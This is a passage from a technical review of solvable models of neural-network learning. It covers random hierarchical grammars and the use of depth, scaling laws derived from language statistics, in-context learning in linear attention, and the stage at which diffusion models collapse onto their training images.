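The exponential fits better when the output weights take only one or two values. For Gaussian output weights, the result is inconclusive, and changing the error threshold reverses which fit is better for Adam. Specialisation may be easier with Gaussian weights because the strongest units stand out.

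These fits concern only two algorithms, and they cover too limited a range of sizes to exclude a steep power law. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the quadratic approximation when specialisation is hard. The evidence for the perceptron's hard phase is stronger, because mathematicians have proved that at least message passing fails there.

More data should eventually help the student specialise. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, a student that uses each example once first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target, then needs on the order of dʳ examples to specialise, where d is the number of inputs and r is the lowest degree above two in the activation function. For r = 3 and d = 150, that is about 3.4 million examples, ignoring constants, compared with 22,500 at α = 1.

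## Random grammars and the use of depth

The random deep teachers of the previous section give no reason to prefer deep networks, since adding layers only made the task harder. A common explanation for why deep networks succeed is that real data are hierarchical. In images, for example, edges form eyes and ears, which form faces, and each layer of a network might handle one level. Gaussian inputs have no such hierarchy, so testing this idea requires a different kind of random data.

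*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a random grammar whose rules expand a class label into a string of symbols.

### A grammar small enough to write out

The model expands the label into a string in L steps. In the first step, a rule replaces the label with a group of s symbols. In each later step, rules replace every symbol with a group of s lower-level symbols, so the final string has d = s^L symbols. Each symbol has m possible expansions, called synonyms, and the model picks one at random. No group can come from two different symbols, so every string has exactly one label. The theorist draws the rules at random and then keeps them fixed. The student network trains only on the finished strings and their labels.

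Here is a grammar with two classes, two levels, groups of two and two synonyms per symbol:

| Symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | PQ or QR |
| Class 2 | PR or RP |
| P | ab or cc |
| Q | ba or ac |
| R | bb or ca |

To produce a class 1 string, the generator might choose PQ, then ab for P and ba for Q, which gives abba. The grammar produces 16 strings, eight in each class. Changing only the last letter of abba gives abbb, which belongs to class 2, while changing the first two letters gives ccba, which is still in class 1. The number of letters two strings share therefore poorly predicts whether they have the same label.

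A student does better by counting how many of the strings that begin with each pair of symbols belong to class 1. Half of the strings that begin with ab do, as do half of those that begin with cc. All the strings that begin with ba or ac belong to class 1, and none of those that begin with bb or ca do. The student can infer that ab and cc are synonyms, as are ba and ac, and bb and ca. Replacing each pair with a single symbol, the same one for synonyms, shortens the strings from four symbols to two and leaves only four different strings to learn.

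### How many examples a deep network needs

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, whose filters each covered exactly one group. They counted a grammar as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing. With n_c classes, this took about

n_c × m^L

examples, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Fully connected networks with more than L layers behaved similarly.

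Suppose a grammar has eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms per symbol, groups of two and four levels. Its strings then have 16 symbols, and the formula gives 8 × 8⁴ = 32,768 required examples. The grammar can produce 8¹⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, different strings, so the network needs to see only about one in nine billion. A fifth level would double the length of the strings and multiply the required examples by eight, to 262,144, while the number of possible strings would rise to about 8 × 10²⁸.

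Networks with a single hidden layer needed far more examples. In experiments with two-level grammars, the number they needed was proportional to the total number of possible strings, which grows exponentially with string length. Deep networks in the lazy regime had the same problem, even when their filters matched the grammar's groups. Depth therefore helped only when the layers could learn features.

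### How counts reveal synonyms

The formula follows from comparing a signal with sampling noise. In the example with 16-symbol strings, 64 different pairs can occupy the first two positions. If these pairs carried no information about the label, each of the eight classes would account for 12.5% of every pair's occurrences.

The random rules upset this balance slightly. Within one class, the generator goes from the label to the first pair by making four choices, each among eight expansions. This gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible routes to 64 pairs, or 64 routes per pair on average. As with coin tosses, the actual number varies by about √64 = 8, an eighth of the average. A class's share of a pair's occurrences therefore differs from 12.5% by about 1.6 percentage points. Synonyms have exactly the same shares because they come from the same symbol.

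The student has to estimate these shares from its training set. Each combination of a pair and a class occurs in about n/512 of the n examples, so the relative error of the count is about √(512/n), or one eighth when n = 32,768. With fewer examples, the noise hides the differences between pairs that are not synonyms. A larger vocabulary increases the signal and the noise by the same factor, so vocabulary size does not appear in the formula.

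The higher levels take less data to learn. Once the student can replace each pair with the symbol it came from, the same calculation applies to a grammar with one fewer level, which gives 4,096 examples. As *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) points out, the lowest-level rules are the hardest to learn, so they determine the total number of examples needed.

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues analysed a small network that sees only one group of symbols. Its first training step changes the weights for each group by an amount that depends only on how often the group occurs in each class, so with enough data the weights for synonyms change by the same amount. An algorithm that compares a group's shares in all the classes at once could reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of √n_c, to about 11,600 in the example. The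 researchers left open whether ordinary training can do as well.

A network with one hidden layer has no later layer that could look for groups among the recovered symbols. It has to relate whole strings to labels, which is probably why it needs so much more data.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the supposed cause. They chose rules under which each group is equally common in all classes, so counting groups gives no information about the class. The simplest case is parity, where class 1 might expand to PP or QQ and class 2 to PQ or QP. Deep networks with matching filters then stayed close to random guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. A hierarchy and a deep network are therefore not enough unless small parts of the input are also correlated with the label.

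### Do hidden layers ignore synonyms?

If a trained network replaces groups with the symbols they came from, swapping one synonym for another should not change the activations in its hidden layers. To test this, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues swapped every group at one level of a string for a randomly chosen synonym and measured the change in each layer's activations. They divided the mean squared change by the mean squared difference between the activations for two unrelated strings. A ratio of 1 means that the swap changes the layer's activations as much as an unrelated string would, and 0 means that it does not change them.

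The ratio for the second layer was close to 1 with small training sets and close to 0 with large ones. The drop came at different numbers of examples for grammars with different depths and vocabularies, but the curves coincided when the researchers divided the number of examples by n_c × m^L. In a three-level grammar, the second layer learned to ignore swaps at the lowest level, the third layer at the next level, and the fourth at the top level. All three changes happened at about the same training set size, and the test error fell with them.

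The evidence from real images is much weaker. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and so estimated that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks need a comparable number, but nobody measured the numbers of levels and synonyms, and the range is wide enough that agreement was likely.

### A proof for deep networks

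These results came from experiments and an approximate calculation. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about m^L examples, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly.

Their network trains one layer at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer uses ridge regression on random features to predict the label from the first group of symbols alone. That group contains too little information for a good prediction, but the layer's output approximates the probability of each class given the group, so synonyms produce nearly the same output. The random features of the next layer then turn nearby outputs into almost identical vectors and distant ones into almost perpendicular ones. This keeps small errors from building up, and the procedure can repeat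 at the next level.

The proof assumes that the network's designer knows the group size, that no group has two possible parents, and that groups with different parents have sufficiently different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues showed that random rules meet the last condition with high probability when m, s and the vocabulary grow like the logarithm of the string's length. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for networks with residual connections, which are also trained layer by layer.

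Neither proof covers training all the layers together, which is what engineers usually do. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more data still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments, so the advantage of depth in this model is only partly proved.

### A tree that a linear classifier can read

Some hierarchies do not require a deep network. Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, studied a simpler tree in which every symbol is +1 or −1. The root symbol is the label. Each symbol has two children, and each child independently takes the opposite value with probability ε and the same value otherwise. After ℓ levels there are N = 2^ℓ leaves, and the student must infer the label from them.

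A linear classifier can take a majority vote among the leaves, which is almost as accurate as the best possible prediction because every leaf is more likely to agree with the label than to disagree. In the Random Hierarchy Model, by contrast, a symbol's meaning depends on its neighbours. In the small grammar, for example, the letter a occurs in expansions of P, Q and R. The need for depth therefore comes from the rules for combining symbols, not from the tree itself.

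Gaussian equivalence fails even for this simple tree. If exactly one of the root's two children flips, the two halves of the tree favour opposite answers and the vote is no better than chance. The error is therefore at least ε, or 1% for ε = 0.01. A Gaussian vote count with the same mean and variance would give an error below one in a million. Garnier-Brun and colleagues corrected the prediction by keeping the exact distribution of the vote and treating only the remaining variation as Gaussian. Their replica formula closely matched simulations of logistic regression on trees with 64 to 16,384 leaves.

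The formula also predicts an unusual learning curve. For ε between about 0.080 and 0.146, the number of examples the student needs to find the majority vote grows more slowly than the number of leaves, N. At ε = 0.12 it grows like N^0.58, which is roughly 650 examples for 65,536 leaves if we ignore constants. With a weak ridge penalty, a double-descent peak follows when the number of examples is comparable to N. Above 0.146, the leaves of a very deep tree contain no usable information about the label.

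### Predicting a scaling exponent from text

The comparison of signal and noise that explains how networks find synonyms also applies to ordinary text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict how fast a language model's loss falls as the amount of training text grows. The theory uses two measurements and needs no artificial grammar.

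The first is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For each pair of tokens, a matrix records the difference between how often one follows the other at a distance of n tokens and how often this would happen by chance. The largest singular value of this matrix measures the strength of the correlation and falls roughly as n^(−β).

The other measurement is how much a longer context helps. The conditional entropy is an ideal predictor's average uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens. As n grows, the gap between this entropy and its limit shrinks roughly as n^(−γ).

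The derivation has three steps:

1. A correlation estimated from P training tokens has a random error of about 1/√P. A model can detect correlations at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)).
2. Suppose the model makes nearly ideal use of every token within this context. Its loss is then close to the conditional entropy for a context of that length.
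3. Substituting the length of the context into n^(−γ) shows that the reducible part of the loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

Step 2 is the main assumption. If the model learned to use nearby tokens more slowly than its context grew, the slower process would set the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect this to happen with kernel methods, shallow networks and simple word-counting models, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length.

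They tested the prediction on TinyStories and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, using models large enough that only the data limited the loss. The last two rows of the table give 95% intervals for the exponents fitted to the resulting curves, starting from the smallest amounts of data.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
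|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

According to the prediction, ten times as much TinyStories text makes the useful context 3.7 times as long and lowers the reducible loss by 35%. For WikiText, the same increase lowers the loss by 28%. Halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText.

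The researchers also tested the theory on the loss curve for each context length separately. These curves look very different, since predictions from long contexts start to improve only after much more training. The theory predicts that they will all fall on a single curve when the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β), and they did for both texts. This is stronger evidence than the match between two exponents, because it tests the proposed mechanism at many context lengths. The researchers also checked the main assumption on TinyStories. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted overall rate, as the theory requires.

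The one exception was a model with the LLaMA architecture trained on TinyStories. Its curves coincided best when β was between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88, though the overall exponent was still compatible with the prediction.

Counting cannot give the conditional entropy for long contexts, because most of them never occur twice. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues therefore estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, their central estimate of γ rests on only three context lengths. The correlations in that text also follow two different power laws, and they used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. They fitted γ and the learning curves without subtracting an irreducible loss, so the warning of Barkeshli and colleagues about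 such fits applies here too.

The agreement also covers a limited range. For TinyStories, the fitted exponent fell to between 0.149 and 0.175 when the fit included 12 points. The researchers expect the prediction to fail once the useful context approaches the longest the model can process. With the largest data sets tested, the useful context was only a few tens of tokens. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody has tested the formula at that scale. Still, the formula predicts the exponent from quantities other than the learning curve, which the models with power-law features had not done for language models.

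### A hierarchy of kinds

The Random Hierarchy Model describes how parts form wholes. Another type of hierarchy sorts examples into nested kinds, such as spaniels within dogs and dogs within mammals. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) built random data with this structure to test interpretability methods, which try to identify the variables that a trained network represents internally. Such methods are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the right answer.

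The construction comes from percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when each site of a lattice is occupied at random. Here the occupied sites are the data points. At a critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law. In high dimensions the clusters have practically no loops, so each one is effectively a tree.

The hierarchy comes from an imagined process that adds the links between neighbouring sites one at a time in random order. Each link joins two clusters and creates a hidden variable that applies to every point in the merged cluster. Variables created early cover a few similar points, while later ones cover broad categories. Each variable receives a random Gaussian value, and a point's target is the sum of the values of all the variables that apply to it, divided by the square root of their number. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson also found a fast algorithm that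 generates a cluster together with its hidden variables, so producing large data sets takes little computation.

They trained a network with three residual blocks on 200,000 points from a single cluster. The network explained 94% of the variance of the targets, compared with 51% for ridge regression. They then used linear regression to predict each hidden variable from the network's activations. This was consistently more accurate than predicting from the raw inputs, so training had made the hidden variables easier to recover with a linear model. The improvement was smallest for the broadest categories, possibly because the positions of the points already reveal them.

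All three blocks represented the variables about equally well. This differs from the Random Hierarchy Model, where successive layers learn to ignore swaps at successive levels. The percolation task may not require such a progression. In that task, copying the target of the nearest data point explained 94% of the variance, whereas nearby strings in a random grammar often have different labels.

These experiments show that the activations contain the hidden variables, but not that the network uses them to compute its output. Testing that would require changing the activations and observing the effect. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson also propose using the data to study sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool that breaks activations into many rarely active features. On language models, larger autoencoders often split one broad feature into several narrower ones. With percolation data,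 researchers could check whether the narrower features match real subcategories.

### Beyond fixed trees

In the Random Hierarchy Model, every string has a tree of the same shape, so a group always occupies the same positions, and convolutional filters of the right size can line up with the groups from the start. In real sentences, the positions vary. The verb directly follows its subject in "the dog barked", but four words separate them in "the dog that lives next door barked". A network trained on real language therefore has to learn where the groups are as well as what they mean. Images raise a similar problem, because objects can appear anywhere, change size and block one another from view.

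The rule against ambiguity is also unrealistic. The word "saw" can be a tool or the past tense of "see", and only the context shows which. The counting argument assumes that identical groups always have the same parent, so it would need to change for such words.

All m expansions of a symbol are equally common in the model, whereas in real language some words and phrases are far more common than others. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues suggested that unequal frequencies could replace the single threshold with several, because a student would need more data to learn the rarer expansions. They also proposed adding errors to the rules. Percolation data have categories of very unequal size but no rules for combining parts.

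The text-based prediction avoids these assumptions because it uses only measured correlations and entropies, but it assumes that a model cannot use distant tokens until their pairwise correlations stand out from the noise. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues note that this is not always true. On simple hierarchical data, transformers follow the predicted scaling, but convolutional networks can learn from fewer examples because they apply the same weights at every position. They doubt that this advantage carries over to natural language, but a different architecture or training method might still improve on the exponents they measured.

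## Simplified attention and learning from examples in the prompt

Transformers, the networks used for the text learning curves in the previous section, use attention to combine information from different tokens. Each token i is represented by a list of numbers, zᵢ. To update token i, an attention layer gives every token j a score, (Qzᵢ)·(Kzⱼ), where Q and K are trainable matrices. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The layer then uses these weights to average the zⱼ, multiplies the average by a third trainable matrix, V, and adds the result to zᵢ.

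If a prompt lists a few English words with their Italian translations and ends with another English word, a large language model can usually supply the translation, even though its weights stay fixed. This ability is called in-context learning. In the earlier models, learning meant changing the weights. Here the training phase, called pretraining, has to produce a network that can learn from examples in the prompt without changing its weights further.

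### A regression problem in every prompt

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) solves a version in which every prompt is a small linear regression. A prompt contains ℓ examples. Each has an input x of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and a label y = w·x plus noise of variance ρ. The prompt ends with one more input, x_q, whose label the student must predict. The task vector w is the same throughout a prompt but can differ between prompts. The student trains on n prompts, whose tasks come from a fixed list of k random vectors.

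Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves, divided by ℓ, as weights. Lu and colleagues also set one group of weights to zero, because the symmetry of the problem suggests that they are useless. Apart from a minor term that depends on the average squared label, the prediction is then

ŷ = x_q·Γŵ, where ŵ = (d/ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The vector ŵ is a rough estimate of the task. As the prompt gets longer, the average of yx approaches w/d, so ŵ approaches w, and a student whose matrix Γ is close to the identity predicts well. Γ combines the entries of Q, K and V. It has d² entries, each of which multiplies the product of a coordinate of x_q and a coordinate of ŵ. Pretraining is therefore ridge regression with about d² features, to which random matrix theory applies.

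The formula for ŵ amounts to a single step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, a crude way to do regression. With ρ = 0.01, unlimited pretraining and as many examples as inputs, the student's squared error is 0.51, while ridge regression on the same prompt, the best method here, has an error of about 0.11. With ten times as many examples, the student's error is 0.10 and ridge regression's is 0.011.

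### How much pretraining the student needs

Lu and colleagues study a high-dimensional limit in which the number of examples per prompt, ℓ, and the number of tasks, k, grow in proportion to d, while the number of prompts, n, grows in proportion to d². Estimating w takes on the order of d examples in the prompt, covering all the directions a task can have takes on the order of d tasks, and fitting Γ takes on the order of d² prompts. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but the predictions closely matched simulations with 100 inputs.

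Without a ridge penalty, the error has a double-descent peak at n = d², where the number of prompts equals the number of weights. For long prompts and many tasks, the formula reduces to the one for ordinary least squares with d² parameters. If d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the error is 0.52 with 5,000 prompts and 0.20 with 9,000. It rises to 1.01 with 9,900, about the same as the error from always predicting zero, and falls to 0.02 with 20,000. Lu and colleagues doubt that the peak would occur in language models, which see most of their training text only once.

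Longer prompts can also increase the error. When k is less than d and n is more than kd, an unregularised student's error on new tasks grows without limit as prompts get longer. A long prompt determines its task almost exactly, so the estimates ŵ hardly vary outside the k directions that the training tasks span. The student can then fit label noise with very large weights in the remaining directions, and a new task usually has components there.

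### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

A student could do well in pretraining by memorising the k tasks and working out which one a prompt uses. To detect this, Lu and colleagues compared the error on new random tasks with the error on the pretraining tasks. For a pure memoriser, which averages the pretraining tasks weighted by how well each fits the prompt, the gap closes extremely slowly as k grows, because k must be exponential in d before every new task is close to a pretraining task.

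The gap for linear attention closes much sooner. When the prompts and the pretraining set are very large and there is little noise, the gap is about 1 − k/d for k below d and zero for k above d. With d = 100 inputs and k = 50 tasks, for example, the listed tasks span half of the directions. The student learns to ignore the other half, so it loses half of the squared length of a typical new task. Once k exceeds d, the listed tasks span every direction and the student can solve tasks it has never seen. For shorter prompts the change is gradual, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to d/k.

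Lu and colleagues wanted to explain an experiment from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). In that paper, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the same kind of prompt, with eight inputs and up to 16 examples. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser. With more tasks, it did better than the memoriser on new tasks and eventually matched ridge regression.

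They then gave the transformer more prompts without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra prompts brought its predictions closer to the memoriser's and so made it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, the extra prompts brought its predictions closer to those of ridge regression, even though the memoriser would have had a lower pretraining loss.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight inputs to 2¹⁶ for 32. The solvable model also predicts a threshold proportional to the number of inputs, but with one task per input instead of about 2,000.

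Part of this difference comes from the definitions. Raventós and colleagues measured the number of tasks above which further training stops favouring memorisation, and their transformers had begun to solve new tasks well below that number. The two students also differ in what they can memorise, because Γ can store the directions the tasks occupy but not thousands of separate tasks, while an eight-layer transformer has room for many of them. Consistent with this, a smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks, and weight decay lowered the threshold.

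### Tests on fuller transformers

Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments with 20, 40 and 80 inputs on networks the theory does not cover. These included linear attention with all of its weights trained, softmax attention, and stacks of two or three blocks, each combining softmax attention with a small fully connected network. All showed double descent. The theory predicts that the number of prompts at which a network can no longer fit its training set grows as d². The fitted exponents were 1.87 for linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention, 2.13 for two blocks and 2.08 for three.

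In the network with two blocks, the gap between new and listed tasks approached zero at somewhat below one task per input. Raventós and colleagues found a very different threshold, although they also trained nonlinear transformers. The amount of pretraining may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues used 10d² prompts in this test, or 64,000 for 80 inputs, while Raventós and colleagues used 128 million prompts for eight inputs, which gave their networks far more opportunity to memorise.

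The comparison supports the predicted scaling more strongly than it supports the predicted values. All these tests also used artificial regression problems as prompts, so they varied the network but not the data.

### Yes-or-no labels and repeated steps

*In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical labels with random yes-or-no answers whose probabilities depend on w·x, and the student must predict a probability. With too few pretraining prompts, some setting of the weights separates all the yes answers from the no answers, and unregularised training then increases the weights without bound. If the answers are pure coin tosses, this happens below 2d² prompts, which is the perceptron's capacity of two examples per weight. An informative prompt makes the answers easier to separate and so raises this threshold.

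The formula for the student's output contains the true signal, scaled by a constant, and two sources of noise. Longer prompts at test time reduce one source, and more pretraining prompts reduce the other. But less noise does not always make the student's probabilities more trustworthy, because the student can still be underconfident or overconfident, depending on the amount of data. The predicted output distribution closely matched that of linear attention with all weights trained. Softmax attention matched the prediction only broadly, and its outputs varied less than predicted.

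A single step of gradient descent is a poor regression method, so taking several steps should help. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, used this idea to model chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their student outputs an estimate of w, adds it to the prompt and computes a better one:

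new ŵ = ŵ + (d/ℓ) A Σ (yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ)xᵢ.

Pretraining determines the matrix A from one prompt for each of k tasks. Repeating the step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix each time, so the effects of small faults in A can fade or grow. The table shows the formulas' results for 50 inputs, 500 pretraining tasks and noiseless labels.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks needed for stable steps | Effect of many steps |
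|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | Error levels off at 56% of its initial value |
| 60 | 925 | Error falls at first, then grows |
| 100 | 175 | Error falls to zero |

With 25 examples, the prompt contains no information about half of the directions, and more steps cannot supply it. With 60, the prompt contains enough information in principle, but A is too inaccurate to use repeatedly. The best number of steps is then finite and increases as the number of tasks approaches 925. A student with 60 examples can therefore end up worse than one with 25.

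In experiments with 50 inputs and up to 20 steps, softmax attention also showed all three kinds of behaviour, though its error fell more slowly than that of linear attention. The intermediate steps in this model are estimates of a vector. Takanami and Pehlevan did not model steps written in words, so the theory shows one way longer reasoning can do harm, but it does not show that language models are harmed in this way.

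### Position or meaning

The order of the examples in the regression prompts does not matter. In a sentence, however, an attention layer can weight words by their position, for example by always favouring the preceding word, or by their meaning. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, calculated which of these two weightings a softmax layer should learn.

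Their sentences have two tokens, each a list of d Gaussian numbers. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted mixture of both. In the main example, 70% of the mixing comes from softmax attention that depends on the tokens' contents, and 30% from fixed weights that depend only on position. The student is a softmax layer with a single trainable vector of d weights. Its input includes a fixed vector that marks each token's position, with +1 in every coordinate for the first token and −1 for the second.

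The student's training loss has two important minima. The trained vector overlaps with only the position vector at the positional minimum, and with only the teacher's vector at the semantic minimum. With few examples per input dimension, the positional minimum has the lower loss. Above a critical ratio of examples to dimensions, the semantic minimum is lower, and the best solution jumps to it. The critical ratio is higher when more of the teacher's mixing depends on position. The positional minimum is probably lower when examples are few because the position vector is already part of the student's input, whereas the student has to estimate the teacher's d weights from data.

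Cui and colleagues compared this student with a simpler one that learns a fixed 2 × 2 table of mixing weights and so can use only position. Below the critical ratio, the simpler student had the lower test error. Attention did better only with enough data to learn the semantic solution, and in some cases it needed more data than the critical ratio.

The calculation shows which minimum is lowest but not which one training will find. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent reached the predicted minima when it started at the position vector or at the teacher's weights. From random weights, it could reach either minimum or get stuck in a different one. A real network might therefore keep using position after it has enough data to do better.

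### Attention matrices of realistic width

The student model of Cui and colleagues compares tokens along a single direction. In practical transformers, the number of directions is often comparable to d. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025) used the replica method to analyze this case in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*. In an attention-indexed model, the labels depend on the tokens only through scores of the form xₐ·Sx_b, where S is a d × d matrix. In their main example, Q and K are equal, S has rank r, and the labels are the attention weights themselves. The student is Bayes-optimal, and r and d grow in proportion while the number of tokens T stays fixed.

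With softmax attention, the student recovers S exactly once the number of training sequences exceeds

(rd − r²/2)/(T(T + 1)/2 − 1), for r up to d.

The numerator is the number of free parameters in S. The denominator is the number of independent values in each label, which is one less than the T(T + 1)/2 different scores for T tokens because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. For d = 100, r = 50 and two tokens, S has 3,750 free parameters and each label provides two independent values, so 1,875 sequences are enough.

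If the attention layer instead selects only the token with the highest score, the error never reaches zero. For two tokens, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. In this case, each label indicates only which score is larger, much as a perceptron's label indicates only the sign of a weighted sum.

Message passing reached the optimal error in simulations with 100 dimensions, so this problem showed no hard phase. Ordinary gradient descent had a higher error below the recovery threshold, but averaging the solutions from several random starts brought the error close to the optimum. With or without averaging, gradient descent appeared to recover S at the predicted threshold, and Boncoraglio and colleagues could not explain why.

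### Softmax, several layers and language

For some data, linear attention is an accurate substitute for softmax. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that, with Gaussian tokens and infinitely long prompts, the two give the same predictor up to constant terms. The softmax multiplies the density of the tokens by an exponential, which shifts the mean of a Gaussian without changing its shape. The shift is linear in the query, so the softmax-weighted average of the tokens is too. The equivalence does not hold for short prompts or non-Gaussian tokens.

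Most of these theories describe students after training. Truong (2026), in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, analyzed the training of a single softmax query that must pick out informative tokens among irrelevant ones. In high dimensions, a differential equation describes the query's progress, and the query converges to the informative direction. A comparable analysis of a whole transformer would have to track Q, K and V in every layer at once.

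Models with several attention layers are harder to solve. Boncoraglio and colleagues showed that the output of such a model still depends on the data only through one set of scores per layer, and derived general equations for this case. Solving the equations requires recovering several large matrices from observations with correlated noise, and no exact solution to that problem is known. Their explicit results therefore cover only a single layer, and their derivation leaves out the fully connected layers that transformers place between attention layers.

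Language differs from these models mainly in its data. The tokens in a Gaussian prompt are related only through w, whereas words in a sentence depend on one another at many scales. Garnier-Brun and colleagues identify such structure as the area where statistical-mechanics theory lags behind. The quantities in the theory are also hard to measure in text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, and without a count of tasks, we can't tell whether a language model's training data lie above or below the threshold.

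## Diffusion models that generalise before they memorise

The students in the earlier models predicted labels or tokens. A diffusion model instead learns to generate new examples, usually images. Training takes a real image a and mixes it with Gaussian noise z:

x = e^(−t)a + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z.

The noise time t sets the amount of noise, from none at t = 0 to almost pure noise at large t. A network receives x and t and learns to predict z. This is equivalent to learning the score, the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at large t and works back to t = 0 in small steps, following the score and usually adding a little new noise at each step.

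Perfect training would make such a model useless. With n training images, the lowest possible training loss belongs to the exact empirical score,

Σ wᵢ (e^(−t)aᵢ − x)/(1 − e^(−2t)),

where wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of training image aᵢ. Each term pulls x towards one training image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the resulting feedback: the closer x gets to an image, the larger that image's weight becomes, until it has all the weight and the model outputs a copy. In regression, a student can fit every noisy label and still predict well. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that this is impossible here, because a model that fits its training set perfectly can't produce anything new. Trained diffusion models do produce new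 images, so something must keep them away from the perfect fit.

### When a sample commits to a class

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) analysed generation with the exact empirical score. They found that a sample first takes on a class, such as pandas or seashores, and later collapses onto one training image.

The commitment time is easy to derive for two Gaussian clusters with centres m and −m and variance one in every direction. Suppose the squared length of m is d, so that its typical coordinate has size one. At noise time t the clusters still have variance one, but their centres are at ±e^(−t)m, a distance M = √d e^(−t) from the middle. Let u be the sample's position along the line through the centres. Apart from random noise, generation changes u at the rate

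−u + 2M tanh(Mu).

Near the middle, this is approximately (2M² − 1)u. Early in generation M is almost zero, so a sample that drifts to one side returns to the middle. M grows as t falls, and once 2M² exceeds 1, small deviations grow instead of shrinking. The sample then moves towards whichever cluster it happens to be nearer. The change takes place around M = 1, which Biroli and colleagues take as the commitment time:

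t = ½ log d.

For 10,000 dimensions, this is 4.6. At t = 6.6 the centres are 0.14 standard deviations from the middle, so the clusters overlap almost completely. At t = 2.6 the centres are 7.4 standard deviations from the middle, and a sample almost never changes sides.

For real images, the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix replaces d. Biroli and colleagues trained networks on five two-class image datasets. They copied partly generated samples, completed both copies with independent noise, and counted how often the two ended in the same class. The share of matching pairs rose from one half to one around the predicted time, which ranged from 0.56 to 2.05 across the datasets. After they divided the noise time by this prediction, the five curves were very similar.

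### When a sample collapses onto a training image

At noise time t, the noisy versions of one training image fill a ball whose volume is proportional to (1 − e^(−2t))^(d/2). Early in generation these balls overlap, and a sample could have come from many images. The balls shrink as t falls. Collapse begins when all n of them together are too small to cover the region where noisy data lie. For Gaussian data with variance one, this happens when

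n(1 − e^(−2t))^(d/2) = 1.

With 60,000 examples of 1,024 independent pixels, a sample collapses while noise still makes up 98% of its variance. With ten times as many examples, this figure falls only to 97%. Delaying the collapse until noise makes up half of the variance would take 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, examples. The number of examples needed to avoid copying with the exact empirical score therefore grows exponentially with d.

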